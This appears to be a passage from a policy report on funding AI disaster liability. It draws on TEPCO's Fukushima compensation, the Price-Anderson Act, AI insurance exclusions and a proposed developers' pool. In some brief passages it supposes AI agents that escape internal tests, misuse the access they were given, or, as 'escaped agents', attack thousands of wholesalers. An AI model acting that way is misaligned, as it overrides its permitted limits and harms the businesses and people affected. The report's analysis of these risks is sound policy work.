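A company's directors make its safety decisions, and they may care more about their own money than the company's. Forty-eight TEPCO shareholders sued former directors on the company's behalf, according to Fortune (2022). In July 2022 the Tokyo District Court ordered four of the directors to pay TEPCO ¥13.3 trillion, about $97 billion. AFP's *Japan court rejects $92 bn damages verdict against Fukushima operator ex-bosses* (2025) describes the award as probably the largest in a Japanese civil suit. The sum included ¥7.1 trillion for compensating victims, ¥4.6 trillion for decontamination and ¥1.6 trillion for dismantling the plant and treating contaminated water.

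Very few people could pay even a thousandth of that, about ¥13 billion, so the judgment-proof problem is usually worse for directors than for companies. A director who owns ¥500 million loses the same amount whether the award is ¥1 billion or ¥13 trillion. After one defendant died in 2024, his heir accepted liability only up to the value of the estate. Personal liability can still deter people, because most would do a great deal to avoid losing their home and savings. But a much smaller award would deter them nearly as well, and neither award would raise much money for victims.

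The High Court overturned the award in June 2025. It reasoned that if the directors could have foreseen a tsunami above 10 metres, they would have had to shut the plant down at once, since running it during the years needed to build defences would have meant accepting the risk. The evidence therefore had to be strong enough to justify a shutdown, and the court thought it wasn't. Seismologists disagreed about the 2002 forecast, the committee's parent body had rated the reliability of parts of it as fairly low, and the regulator had not objected to TEPCO's plan to study it further. The court also doubted that TEPCO could have finished the defences before March 2011.

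This is a very demanding test. Fukushima Daiichi and its sister plant supplied about 23% of the electricity used in TEPCO's area. At the fuel prices given in the judgment, replacing that power would have cost at least ¥400 billion a year, about fifteen times the highest estimate of the expected loss above. A director could reasonably have refused to pay that and still have approved watertight doors at a small fraction of the cost. The court replied that before 2011 nobody would have relied on watertight buildings alone against a flood several metres deep. But the court treated a shutdown as the minimum response, so the directors' liability depended on the most expensive precaution available.

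The judges also refused to extend the operator's strict liability to its directors. They said the 1961 Act concentrates liability on the company, while directors are liable only if they are at fault. They added that directors of nuclear companies should face a stricter test in future. MarketBeat's *Japanese court rejects damage claims against utility executives over Fukushima disaster* (2025) reports that the plaintiffs said they would appeal to the Supreme Court.

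Shavell noted that criminal law can deter people whose assets are too small for damages to matter. But criminal law also failed against TEPCO's managers. Prosecutors declined to bring charges, but a citizens' panel forced a trial over harm that included the deaths of 44 hospital patients during the evacuation. *Former TEPCO Management Not Responsible for Fukushima Nuclear Disaster*, by the anti-nuclear group CNIC, reports that the Supreme Court upheld the acquittal of two former executives in March 2025.

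AI executives could use many of the same defences. Experts disagree about catastrophic risk, no regulator may have objected, and the safest response to an alarming test result might be to withdraw a model that earns billions. A law that relied on judges to decide years later what executives should have foreseen would probably fail in the same way. A duty to respond to warnings would be easier to enforce. When staff report a serious danger, a named executive would have to record within a fixed time which precautions the company had considered, what each would cost, and why it had rejected any of them. An executive who ignored the report or falsified the record would face a penalty that was a real deterrent but could still be collected, such as two years' pay. This duty would have required a TEPCO executive to respond in writing about the watertight doors in 2008.

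## Requiring insurance and industry pools

A law can only make developers buy as much insurance as insurers will sell them. Congress faced this problem in the 1950s, when insurers would cover only a fraction of the damage from a large nuclear accident. American reactor owners now buy private insurance for the first part of the losses and insure one another for a much larger part.

### How the Price-Anderson Act layers the money

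The money for an American reactor accident comes in three layers. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) gives these figures:

1. Each plant site must carry the most liability insurance that the market offers, currently $500 million.
2. If the damage is greater, the owners of all 95 large commercial reactors pay a retrospective premium of up to $158 million per reactor, whoever caused the accident. A 5% surcharge can raise this to $165.9 million.
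3. The first two layers come to about $16.3 billion, and the industry's liability ends there. Congress decides whether to pay more, and the Act doesn't specify where the money would come from.

Reactor owners pay a retrospective premium only after one of them has an accident, so they don't have to tie up $16 billion in advance. But victims depend on what the owners can pay after the accident. No owner has to pay more than $24.7 million per reactor in a year, so the industry would supply only about $2.3 billion a year and take almost seven years to pay the full $16 billion.

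Nobody has ever had to pay a retrospective premium. Three Mile Island led to more claims than any other American nuclear accident, and the payments came to about $71 million, a seventh of today's first layer. The Congressional Research Service calculates that releases from three reactors at one site, as at Fukushima, would raise the limit to $47.8 billion, because every owner would pay three times. It cites media reports that put the damage to the public from Fukushima at more than $90 billion.

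Critics call the liability limit a subsidy. Supporters reply that it gives victims an assured source of money, which ordinary lawsuits might not provide. The size of the subsidy depends mainly on the chance of a very large accident. If one accident did $90 billion of damage, the industry would pay $16.3 billion and avoid paying $73.7 billion. If such an accident happens once in every 20,000 years of reactor operation, the limit is worth about $3.7 million a year per reactor. If it happens once in every 200,000 years, the limit is worth about $370,000 a year per reactor.

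Published estimates differ just as widely. Dubin and Rothwell put the subsidy at about $22 million a year per reactor in 1990, Heyes and Liston-Heyes cut this to about $2.3 million in 1998, and the Congressional Budget Office estimated about $600,000 in 2008. The government has so far made a little money from the system (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, 2026), but any insurer does until its first large claim.

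### Do reactor owners police each other?

Each owner has some reason to care how the others run their plants, because it pays for their accidents, but the reason is weak. At one large accident per 20,000 reactor-years, an owner would pay on average about $790,000 a year per reactor in retrospective premiums. An owner that paid for inspections of other plants would get back only about a ninety-fifth of what the inspections saved the second layer. Equal shares also give an owner little reason to take care at its own plant, because it pays the same share whichever plant fails. To get much policing out of such a pool, the owners have to set up a body that inspects every plant and share its costs.

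US nuclear plant owners founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, within months of Three Mile Island. Trout and colleagues describe how INPO accredits operators, sends staff from other plants to inspect, and pools incident reports. The owners also have a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, which covers damage to their own plants and gives discounts for good safety practice. In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, Trout (2026) says that critical safety incidents have fallen more than tenfold, and gives insurers much of the credit.

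It is hard to say how much of this large fall INPO caused, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission tightened its own rules after the same accident and operators gained decades of experience. Trout is also not neutral, because his employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), sells insurance for AI agents. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* has 37 authors, of whom nine work for AIUC or the insurers QBE and Generali, and five work for insurance brokers.

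Three Mile Island, rather than retrospective premiums, probably led reactor owners to create INPO. Congress had introduced the premiums in 1975, capped at $5 million per reactor, and owners formed no such body in response. The accident then showed them how much they could lose themselves. The clean-up cost about $1 billion, of which property insurance paid roughly $300 million, and much of the public turned against the industry.

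INPO also seems to have needed a regulator's backing. It criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant after learning that operators were sleeping on duty. INPO then pressured the company's board, and senior executives left. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten almost through the reactor's lid. Both INPO and the regulator had missed the damage for years.

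### What insurers will cover in late 2026

Until recently, many businesses were insured against AI errors only because their policies didn't mention AI, and so didn't exclude it. Lyons (2026) explains in *Arising Out of AI?* that lawyers call this "silent AI" and that insurers are ending it. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard American policies, offered insurers an optional clause that excludes injury and damage "arising out of" generative AI from general liability cover. The clause defines generative AI to include any trained model that can create text, images or code. If the hospital software company in the dosing-error case had a policy with this clause, the policy would pay nothing for the 130 deaths.

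W.R. Berkley, a large insurer, has proposed excluding "any actual or alleged use" of AI from its coverage, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a study by the American think tank CSIS. Under that wording, a victim who merely alleged that AI was involved could leave the defendant uninsured for the claim, and so lose the money they were suing for. More than 60 insurers have asked state regulators to approve AI exclusions, and by April 2026 the regulators had reportedly approved over 80% of the requests. One of these insurers, AIG, says it has no current plans to use the exclusions.

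The wholesaler would first claim on its own cyber policy, which could pay for lost trade. Insurers have been less drastic with cyber policies. *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that most are clarifying how their existing wording applies to AI. A break-in by somebody else's agents is much like any other hack, but a business whose own agent misuses the access it was given may have no claim, because there was no intruder. Some insurers are also discussing exclusions for events in which one model causes losses at many companies at once, which are the events a compensation scheme most needs to cover. In *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* (Hinton, 2026), Erin Kenneally, whose company sells evidence tools to underwriters, says that insurers are removing AI cover faster than they are adding it.

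Excluding a risk from ordinary insurance policies does little harm if someone else must insure it. Every American property and liability policy excludes nuclear accidents, because reactor owners have to insure against them separately. Insurers have introduced AI exclusions without any such requirement for separate insurance. If a law made developers insure covered events, other insurers could exclude those events from their liability policies without leaving victims unprotected. The developers' compulsory policy should then contain no exclusions that the insurer could use to deny victims' claims.

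A few specialists do sell AI cover. Munich Re pays if a model's performance falls below a level written into the policy. AIUC offers cover to companies whose agents pass its quarterly tests. Harbor, a San Francisco startup, has raised $10 million to monitor companies' agents, block harmful actions and insure the remaining risk, as Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) reports. These products may suit a business that deploys an agent, but the limits are tiny compared with what a developer might owe:

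| Cover or loss | Amount |
|---|---|
| Specialist AI policies, maximum per customer | $25–50 million |
| OpenAI's reported cover for AI risks, October 2025 | Up to $300 million |
| Compulsory insurance for one American nuclear site | $500 million |
| Anthropic's copyright settlement | $1.5 billion |
| The escaped agents' attack on 3,000 wholesalers | $12.9 billion |

Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that insurance did not fully pay for Anthropic's settlement. Zeballos-Roig reports in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* that the company also warned investors there might be no single insurer with the capacity to cover a catastrophic incident. Trout's $20 billion ceiling for commercial cover is nearly 70 times what OpenAI had reportedly bought, and no developer could obey a law that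 required that much private insurance next year.

### Why insurers fear correlated losses

Insurers can cope with many claims if the claims are independent. Suppose an insurer sells $1 million of cover to each of 10,000 businesses, and each has a 1% chance of a claim in a year. The insurer expects 100 claims and will very rarely get more than 130, so $130 million is enough for almost any year.

Now suppose all 10,000 businesses use the same model, and claims arise only from a defect that hits every one of them. Claims still average $100 million a year, but they all come in one year out of 100, when they total $10 billion. The insurer has to keep nearly $10 billion available. If investors want an extra 5% a year for putting that money at risk, the insurer's costs rise by about $500 million a year. The premium for each business rises from a little over $10,000 to about $60,000, although the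 businesses are no more dangerous than before.

Real portfolios fall between these extremes. Trout and colleagues report that three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments. Their co-author Kevin Kalinich, of the broker Aon, has said that insurers can't afford an AI provider's mistake that "ends up as 1,000 or 10,000 losses".

Other experts are more optimistic. CSIS cites the insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, who expect a dedicated AI market to develop as the cyber insurance market did, over about 20 years. Trout and colleagues think that businesses could buy billions of dollars of AI cover by 2030 if insurers share data and agree on standards, but they expect private insurers to provide almost nothing for disasters above $50 billion.

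### Do insurers make their customers safer?

Shavell's analysis suggests that compulsory insurance makes companies more careful only if insurers can see what those companies do. Cyber insurance is the closest test of whether insurers can see this for software.

Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who in 2025 studied how cyber insurance had performed, doubt that liability insurers will price AI cover in a way that makes developers safer. According to CSIS's summary of their findings, cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, and they set shallow security requirements and enforced them inconsistently. The insurers also routinely reimbursed ransoms, which may have financed more attacks.

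Trout replies to them in an article that the Institute for Law & AI republished. He admits that some insurers also supplied lawyers who stopped investigators from sharing their findings with the hacked company, because the findings might have proved negligence. But he notes that insurers now scan customers' systems continuously and have agreed to require certain controls, such as a second proof of identity at login.

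This is real evidence that insurers can get businesses to adopt a precaution, though they were slow to do it. Trout and colleagues think that earlier minimum requirements might have reduced the surge in ransomware that drove premiums up sharply in 2020 and 2021. Trout adds that cyber insurance is profitable, but this is much weaker evidence, because an insurer can also profit by raising prices and covering less. Insurance pays only 28% of an insured business's losses in the average breach. The record of cyber insurance mostly supports Schwarcz and Wolff, except on a few simple precautions that an insurer can easily check.

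Trout's stronger argument is that AI developers already have poor incentives. They are racing for market share, can pay only so much for the harm they cause, and have to share the benefits of safety research with competitors. Insurance could therefore make them more careful, even if it would make a well-run company less careful. He also argues that premiums that rise with activity would discourage excessive risk even if insurers can't tell careful developers from careless ones. That would work for dosing errors, which become more common as more hospitals use the model. But agents can escape from an internal test before the model has any customers, so premiums would also have to rise with a developer's internal use of its models.

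He also points to nuclear insurers, who in the 1970s estimated that a serious incident would occur about once every 400 reactor-years. This proved roughly right, whereas a government report estimated once every 20,000. But reactors change slowly, while the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete doubles about every four months by Trout and colleagues' own account, so an equally good estimate for AI could be out of date within a year.

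Strict liability is one of two legal changes that would make insurers more useful. When victims must prove fault, an insurer can save money by hiding evidence of carelessness. Strict liability removes the need to prove fault, so hiding evidence saves much less and preventing accidents is the better investment. Trout's example is American workplace injuries, whose rate fell by half between 1926 and 1945, after the law had made employers liable without fault. He credits both insurers' inspectors and safer machinery, though their separate contributions are hard to measure.

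A developer's insurer should also have the right to test unreleased models and read incident records. Developers withhold some of their most capable models from the public, and CSIS quotes a broker's analysis that insurers are left to "price uncertainty rather than risk".

CSIS would have the government license independent inspectors, as Connecticut plans to do from July 2027. Fathom, the nonprofit that developed this idea, paid for the CSIS study. Weil objects that developers who choose and pay their own inspectors will shop for lenient ones, as banks did with credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. The insurer could choose the inspector instead, because it would lose money if the inspection were careless.

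### Sharing a disaster among five developers

*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani and two AIUC colleagues, 2026) proposes a mutual for frontier AI companies that would enforce standards, review members' incidents and pool safety research. CSIS describes a layered version, with about $500 million of private cover below an industry pool in the low tens of billions of dollars.

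Each American reactor owes about 1% of the second nuclear layer. An AI pool might have only five members, so how they divide the bill matters much more. Here is a $20 billion pool with invented members, and three ways to divide a disaster that uses all of it:

| Member | Yearly AI revenue | Reachable assets | Yearly chance of causing a disaster | Equal shares | Shares by risk | Shares by revenue |
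|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $45 billion | $400 billion | 0.2% | $4 billion | $4 billion | $9 billion |
| B | $30 billion | $150 billion | 0.2% | $4 billion | $4 billion | $6 billion |
| C | $15 billion | $40 billion | 0.3% | $4 billion | $6 billion | $3 billion |
| D | $8 billion | $10 billion | 0.2% | $4 billion | $4 billion | $1.6 billion |
| E | $2 billion | $2 billion | 0.1% | $4 billion | $2 billion | $0.4 billion |

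Equal shares would bankrupt E, and shares by risk would cost it everything it owns. Shares by revenue are affordable, since no company would pay more than a fifth of its assets. But they are unfair to A, which would pay 45% of the bill for disasters while causing a fifth of them. A might prefer to insure itself through a subsidiary, as Google and Microsoft already do for some risks.

The members could fix this with balancing payments. They would still divide the bill for a disaster by revenue, but each year the members that cause more than they pay for would compensate the others. If every disaster uses the whole pool, the yearly averages are:

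| Member | Its share of all disasters | Cost of the disasters it causes | Balancing payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $90 million | $40 million | Receives $50 million |
| B | $60 million | $40 million | Receives $20 million |
| C | $30 million | $60 million | Pays $30 million |
| D | $16 million | $40 million | Pays $24 million |
| E | $4 million | $20 million | Pays $16 million |

E could never pay $2 billion after a disaster and stay in business, but it can probably afford $16 million a year. The payments also reward safety. If C halved its chance of causing a disaster, it would save $30 million a year. If shares were based on revenue alone, it would save $4.5 million, and the rest of the saving would go to its competitors.

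Inspectors can't really tell a 0.2% chance from a 0.3% chance, so the pool would have to use inspections and test results to sort members into rough classes. Members would dispute their class, but even rough classes would give C more reason to improve than having no classes. Membership would also have to be compulsory, because C, as the most dangerous member, would pay the most and would gain by staying out and leaving its victims to bear the risk. Trout suggests that if developers don't form a mutual, the government could require catastrophe cover and make insurers provide it through a joint company.

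### Could one disaster bankrupt the others?

Suppose the escaped agents belong to D. Private insurance pays $500 million of the $12.9 billion and D collapses without paying anything. The other four owe the remaining $12.4 billion: about $6.1 billion from A, $4 billion from B, $2 billion from C and $270 million from E. On paper, all four can afford it.

But an AI disaster might frighten investors away from the whole industry. If every member's assets fell by 80%, C would have $8 billion left and would probably survive, but E would have $400 million and might not. A yearly limit like the one for reactors would help, because E would owe less than $40 million a year if it paid over seven years. The wholesalers can't wait seven years, so someone would have to lend the pool the money. Members could also deposit part of their maximum share in advance, in government bonds rather than AI companies'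 stock.

A pool also cannot spread a risk that all its members share. OpenAI says every lab has the same trouble controlling its agents. If so, two members could have disasters in the same year. The law should therefore limit the total each member owes for disasters in any one year.

The pool should pay victims first and then recover what it can from the developer responsible, with priority over that developer's ordinary creditors. Otherwise, a developer could take excessive risks and leave its competitors to pay for the harm through the pool.

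### Competitors at home and abroad

Reactor owners in 1979 were mostly regional monopolies, so they lost little by letting another owner's engineers inspect their plants. AI developers compete for the same customers, and an inspector from a competitor could learn how to copy a model. An AI industry pool would need to employ its own permanent inspectors and bar them from moving straight to a member company.

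Members might also collude to set standards that newcomers can't afford, or to keep quiet about each other's incidents, since a scandal at one company hurts them all. INPO keeps its evaluations of plants confidential. In the example, A and B would hold three-quarters of the votes if votes were proportional to revenue. Trout notes that American insurers are exempt from much federal antitrust law but not from its ban on boycotts, so a mutual couldn't arbitrarily refuse a member. A startup might still spend years in court proving that a standard was unreasonable. It would be safer to give outsiders a majority on the pool's board, and to have a regulator approve its standards and receive its incident reports.

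The example pool costs its members an average of $200 million a year, or 0.2% of their revenue, which puts them at only a small price disadvantage against foreign competitors. A disaster caused by a developer that never joined is a bigger problem. A country can require developers to join before they sell there, and can charge cloud companies for the foreign open-weight models they offer, but neither rule covers a model that a criminal downloads directly from abroad.

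Britain faces a similar problem with uninsured drivers. Its motor insurers jointly fund a bureau that compensates the victims, so careful drivers ultimately pay. An AI pool could do the same up to a modest limit. In a large disaster, five domestic developers would be paying for harm caused by a foreign competitor's model that they could neither inspect nor withdraw, so it would be fairer for taxpayers to pay.

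## How Fukushima compensation was funded

Japan had no industry pool when the Fukushima reactors melted down. The government had to create one afterwards, lend it the money to pay victims, and plan to recover that money over decades. By the end of July 2026, TEPCO had paid out ¥11.74 trillion, nearly all of which had first come from the state.

### The first ¥190 billion

The only money arranged before the accident was TEPCO's financial security. TEPCO's private insurance did not cover earthquakes or tsunamis, which Takahashi (2016), in *Five years after Fukushima, there are big lessons for nuclear disaster liability*, finds incredible given Japan's seismic history. But the state had promised, for a yearly fee, to pay the required security if an accident had a cause that private insurers excluded.

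TEPCO received ¥188.9 billion from the state under this arrangement. Of that, ¥120 billion was for Fukushima Daiichi and the rest for the nearby Fukushima Daini plant, where residents also had to evacuate. So even the first layer of compensation was public money, though operators had paid something for it.

TEPCO's first estimate of its liability, in October 2011, was more than eight times the financial security for Fukushima Daiichi. By January 2026, TEPCO expected to owe ¥13.67 trillion, and the security for both plants covered about 1.4% of that.

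### Bonds, cash and grants

In August 2011 Japan's parliament created the public body now called the NDF. It works like this:

1. The government gives the NDF special bonds. The NDF pays nothing for them, earns no interest on them and cannot sell them.
2. TEPCO works out what it will owe over the next few weeks and asks the NDF for the money.
3. The NDF cashes in bonds for that amount, and the government borrows from private lenders to pay it.
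4. The NDF passes the cash to TEPCO as a grant.
5. Over the following decades, TEPCO and the other nuclear operators pay yearly contributions to the NDF. The NDF hands this money to the treasury, which repays the lenders.

TEPCO requests compensation funds from the Nuclear Damage Compensation and Decommissioning Facilitation Corporation about once a month. TEPCO's *Financial Assistance from the Nuclear Damage Compensation and Decommissioning Facilitation Corporation* (2026) describes the 171st request, in July 2026, which brought in ¥5.8 billion for payments due by the end of August. Earlier grants came to ¥11.5466 trillion. Together with the security, that makes ¥11.74 trillion, almost exactly what TEPCO had paid out by then, so it has hardly had to advance any of its own money.

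TEPCO records the NDF's grants as income, which offsets the compensation it pays, and counts its contributions to the NDF as a cost each year. It owes the NDF no fixed sum by any fixed date. A loan of ¥11 trillion would have made TEPCO insolvent on paper, because its debts would have exceeded its assets.

The government borrowed ¥8.1 trillion for Fukushima compensation in fiscal 2024 (the year to March 2025), nearly all of it to replace older loans, according to the state's accounts. Comparing this figure with the grants suggests that the government had already recovered roughly ¥3 trillion.

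### The plan for repayment

The bonds pay for decontamination and the storage of contaminated soil as well as for victims' losses. The government has chosen a different source of repayment for each, as Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) set out in December 2023:

| Cost | Estimate | Source of repayment |
|---|---|---|
| Victims' compensation | ¥9.2 trillion | Contributions from TEPCO and other nuclear operators |
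| Decontamination | ¥4.0 trillion | Profit from selling the NDF's TEPCO shares |
| Interim storage of soil and waste | ¥2.2 trillion | The state's energy account |
| Total | ¥15.4 trillion | |

Dismantling the reactors is a separate cost, which METI estimates at ¥8 trillion. TEPCO has to save this money itself, and the NDF gives those savings priority when it decides how much TEPCO can afford to contribute towards compensation.

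Special contributions come only from TEPCO. The NDF sets the amount each year according to TEPCO's finances, and by law it must ask for as much as possible. TEPCO must pay them from its profits and cannot add them to its regulated electricity prices.

Every nuclear operator pays **general contributions**, including those whose plants were undamaged. These total just under ¥200 billion a year, of which TEPCO pays ¥67.6 billion. In return, the NDF would also help the other operators if they had an accident. The arrangement resembles the American retrospective premium, except that Japanese operators learned of the obligation only after the Fukushima accident. They can include these contributions in their regulated prices.

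**Grid charges** supply part of the general contributions. Since 2020, companies that run power lines have collected about ¥60 billion a year for this purpose, and they will continue for 40 years. The government reasoned that operators should have been saving for accidents since the 1960s, so earlier customers had paid too little for nuclear power. But everyone who uses the grid pays the charge, including people who buy solar power and people too young to have benefited from the earlier low prices.

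**The energy account** gets its money for soil storage from a tax on electricity sales. It paid the NDF ¥47 billion in fiscal 2024. At that rate, paying the full ¥2.2 trillion would take about 47 years. The NDF returns the money to the treasury to reduce the debt in another state account.

The NDF bought ¥1 trillion of TEPCO shares in 2012, which gave it control of the company. The government hopes to sell them for ¥4 trillion more than the NDF paid.

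### How the estimate grew

TEPCO has raised its estimate of what it will owe 24 times and has never lowered it. TEPCO's September 2026 progress report shows the figure rising from ¥1.01 trillion in October 2011 to ¥13.76 trillion in March 2026. The government has had to raise the limit on the NDF's bonds three times to keep up:

| Date | TEPCO's latest estimate | Limit on the bonds |
|---|---|---|
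| December 2011 | ¥1.70 trillion | ¥5 trillion |
| December 2013 | ¥4.91 trillion | ¥9 trillion |
| December 2016 | ¥8.37 trillion | ¥13.5 trillion |
| December 2023 | ¥13.20 trillion | ¥15.4 trillion |
| March 2026 | ¥13.76 trillion | ¥15.4 trillion |

The first estimates were so low partly because TEPCO counts only losses that it can foresee with reasonable certainty. In 2011 nobody knew when evacuees could return or how much soil contractors would have to remove, so TEPCO left out much of the cost of evacuation and soil removal. A minister deciding how much to borrow could easily have mistaken the estimate for a forecast of the final bill.

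METI's explanation of the last increase in the bond limit, by ¥1.9 trillion, shows how costs can still appear after 12 years:

- About ¥0.5 trillion came from new official guidelines on compensation, which followed a Supreme Court decision and increased payments to some 1.48 million people.
- Another ¥0.5 trillion was for housing. METI had relied on general statistics and assumed ¥40 million per case. Once enough evacuees had bought new homes, the real figure turned out to be about ¥56 million, and there were about 30,000 cases.
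- About ¥0.3 trillion was for a completely new loss. In August 2023 TEPCO began releasing treated water from the plant into the sea, and China and other places restricted imports of Japanese seafood.
- Storing more contaminated soil would cost a further ¥0.6 trillion, because the government had decided to clean up parts of the worst-affected zone.

Only the housing increase was an arithmetic mistake. The other increases followed from decisions that judges, ministers and foreign governments made years after the accident. As late as March 2025, TEPCO raised the estimate for the water release by about ¥54 billion, according to its summary of that change.

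If parliament had set aside a fixed ¥5 trillion in 2011, the money would have run out before February 2017, when payments reached about ¥7 trillion. The open-ended arrangement avoided this, but the government had promised to cover a bill it couldn't estimate even to the nearest ¥10 trillion.

METI says the extra victims' compensation won't raise the yearly general contributions, and so won't raise electricity prices. That is true for any single year, but the operators must pay for longer. All the contributions together bring in about ¥300 billion a year, so recovering another ¥1.3 trillion takes more than four years, and taxpayers pay the interest in the meantime.

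### Will the money come back?

In *Japan says repayment of TEPCO Fukushima cleanup delayed*, Yamaguchi (2022) reported for AP that the government expected to recover its money, then more than ¥10 trillion, later than planned because of technical difficulties and TEPCO's worsening finances. TEPCO's finances have worsened further since then.

The NDF and TEPCO's *Fifth Comprehensive Special Business Plan* (2026), which the government approved in January, sets a target for TEPCO to pay about ¥200 billion a year towards compensation. By simple arithmetic, contributions from all operators would reach the ¥9.2 trillion of victims' compensation around 2040.

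That date is probably optimistic. The plan's financial projections include only about ¥168 billion a year from TEPCO, made up of ¥100 billion in special contributions and its ¥67.6 billion share of the general ones. They also assume that TEPCO restarts reactors at its Kashiwazaki-Kariwa nuclear plant. Each restart would improve the company's yearly results by about ¥100 billion, roughly enough to cover a year's special contribution. Repayment therefore depends partly on TEPCO running more reactors.

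Even with the restart, the NDF and TEPCO don't expect the company's finances to improve fundamentally. TEPCO has spent more cash than it brought in every year since fiscal 2018. It expected to lose ¥739 billion in fiscal 2025, mainly because preparing to remove melted fuel would cost ¥903 billion more than it had allowed for.

The share sale looks much less likely to succeed. To make a ¥4 trillion profit, the government wants TEPCO to be worth ¥7.5 trillion. The plan uses a typical ratio of share price to yearly profit, 17, so TEPCO would have to earn about ¥450 billion a year. Its projected profit for the year to March 2035 is only ¥300 billion, which would make it worth ¥5.1 trillion at the same ratio. If the NDF owned two thirds of TEPCO, its shares would be worth ¥3.4 trillion. That is ¥2.4 trillion more than the NDF paid, which would leave the government ¥1.6 trillion short of its target.

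The NDF and TEPCO themselves say they see no path to the ¥4 trillion. They are looking for outside partners to invest in TEPCO, and may also sell shares or assets of any joint business. But TEPCO has failed to form another large alliance since it set up the power company JERA with Chubu Electric in 2015.

Two of the sources of repayment also conflict, because every yen that TEPCO pays as a special contribution reduces its profit and therefore the value of its shares. If TEPCO is valued at 17 times its yearly profit, a lasting contribution of ¥100 billion a year lowers its value by up to ¥1.7 trillion, ignoring tax. The NDF says it tries to balance contributions against share value.

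### Who finally pays

Interest is the most direct cost to taxpayers. Contributions repay only the amount borrowed, and general taxation pays the interest, according to the Finance Ministry's 2025 guide to the state's special accounts. Japan's Board of Audit, which checks public spending, first estimated the interest at about ¥80 billion on ¥5 trillion of lending (AsiaNews, *TEPCO's losses to cost US$ 800 million to Japanese taxpayers*). After the bond limit rose to ¥13.5 trillion, the board estimated ¥218.2 billion over up to 34 years (Asahi Shimbun, *Study*).

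Those sums are small because Japanese interest rates were close to zero, but rates have since risen. The government budgeted ¥42.8 billion for interest in fiscal 2025, so interest for that year alone could reach a fifth of what the auditors had expected over three decades. The government may spend less than budgeted, as it did the year before. But with ¥8.1 trillion of debt, each extra percentage point of interest costs taxpayers about ¥81 billion a year.

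Here is roughly who pays each year, using the plan's assumptions for TEPCO and the latest budget figures above for the state:

| Payment | Yearly amount | Who bears most of it |
|---|---|---|
| TEPCO's special contribution | ¥100 billion | TEPCO's shareholders, including the NDF |
| TEPCO's general contribution | ¥68 billion | Electricity customers |
| Other operators' general contributions | About ¥125 billion | Electricity customers |
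| State payment for soil storage | ¥47 billion | Electricity customers, through a tax |
| Interest | Up to ¥43 billion | Taxpayers |

Only about a quarter of this comes from TEPCO's profits. The NDF holds more than half of TEPCO's votes, and could hold more than two thirds if it converted its preferred shares, so much of even that quarter reduces the value of a public investment.

Takahashi argues that Japanese taxpayers are bearing the burden in practice. They had supplied the cash by 2016, but electricity customers will repay most of the victims' compensation over the long run. Taxpayers bear the interest and most of the risk that the shares never sell for enough. Since almost everyone in Japan both pays taxes and uses electricity, the main difference is how the cost is divided between rich and poor. A charge on electricity takes a larger share of a poor household's income than income tax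 does.

Private shareholders have lost much of their investment, but not all of it. The share price fell by around 90% in the months after the accident, and the NDF's purchase diluted their holdings. TEPCO used to pay roughly ¥80 billion a year in dividends but has paid none since the accident, so shareholders have missed out on about ¥1.2 trillion over 15 years.

Lenders did much better. In May 2011 the chief cabinet secretary, Yukio Edano, suggested that banks should forgive some of TEPCO's older loans. They didn't, and TEPCO has kept paying its debts. The NDF and TEPCO have instead asked the banks to renew existing loans and make new ones. Lending to a weak company is a real commitment, but the banks earn interest on the loans.

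Other utilities have to pay for an accident they didn't cause, but they can pass much of the cost on to customers. Since Japan opened its household electricity market to competition in 2016, they may have had to absorb some of it to avoid losing business.

### Why the government kept TEPCO alive

TEPCO was practically insolvent soon after the accident, as Miyazaki notes. The government could have let it go bankrupt but had three main reasons not to.

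The first was the financial system. TEPCO was Japan's largest issuer of corporate bonds, accounting for nearly 10% of the total. According to Miyazaki, investors had considered its bonds almost as safe as government debt, so the biggest banks, insurers and pension funds all held a lot of them. A default weeks after the earthquake might have spread losses through the whole economy.

The second was the plant, where TEPCO's staff were trying to cool three melted reactors while the company also supplied electricity to Tokyo. TEPCO needed to buy fuel and equipment on credit, and suppliers avoid a company that may not pay.

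The third was the victims, who ranked behind the holders of TEPCO's roughly ¥5 trillion of bonds. Suppose a bankruptcy had raised ¥10 trillion from TEPCO's business, and TEPCO owed victims ¥8 trillion and other creditors ¥5 trillion. The bondholders would have taken the first ¥5 trillion, leaving ¥5 trillion for the remaining ¥13 trillion of claims. Victims and the other creditors would have received about 38% of what they were owed.

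Many victims would have done even worse because they could not have claimed for later damage. In October 2011, TEPCO could estimate only 7% of the compensation it now expects to pay. A fishing company that lost its Chinese customers in 2023, for example, would have received nothing.

Critics of the rescue can argue that bankruptcy need not stop a company from operating. Japan Airlines entered court-supervised reorganisation in January 2010 and kept flying. Its shareholders lost everything, its lenders forgave about ¥520 billion, and the state-backed fund that rescued it made a large profit when the airline returned to the stock market in 2012. An airline with empty seats is easier to restructure than a utility with three melted reactors and unlimited liability, but the case shows that a government can keep a service running without protecting the company's investors.

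The government could also have protected the victims separately. The new law Parliament was already writing could have had the state pay them in full and take over their claims against TEPCO. In the example above, the state would then have recovered ¥3.1 trillion from the bankruptcy, and the other creditors, mostly banks, would have lost the same amount. That is about as much as TEPCO would pay in 30 years of special contributions at ¥100 billion a year. But if the business had sold for only ¥7 trillion, the state would have recovered just ¥1.2 trillion. The state would also have had to find another owner for the ruined plant.

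The rescue also weakened lenders' incentive to care about safety. A bank that expects to lose money in an accident may ask a nuclear operator about its tsunami defences, or charge it more interest if the answers are poor. TEPCO's banks saw the government charge electricity customers rather than let the banks take a loss. Lenders to other companies that seem too important to fail, including large AI developers, could reasonably expect the same protection.

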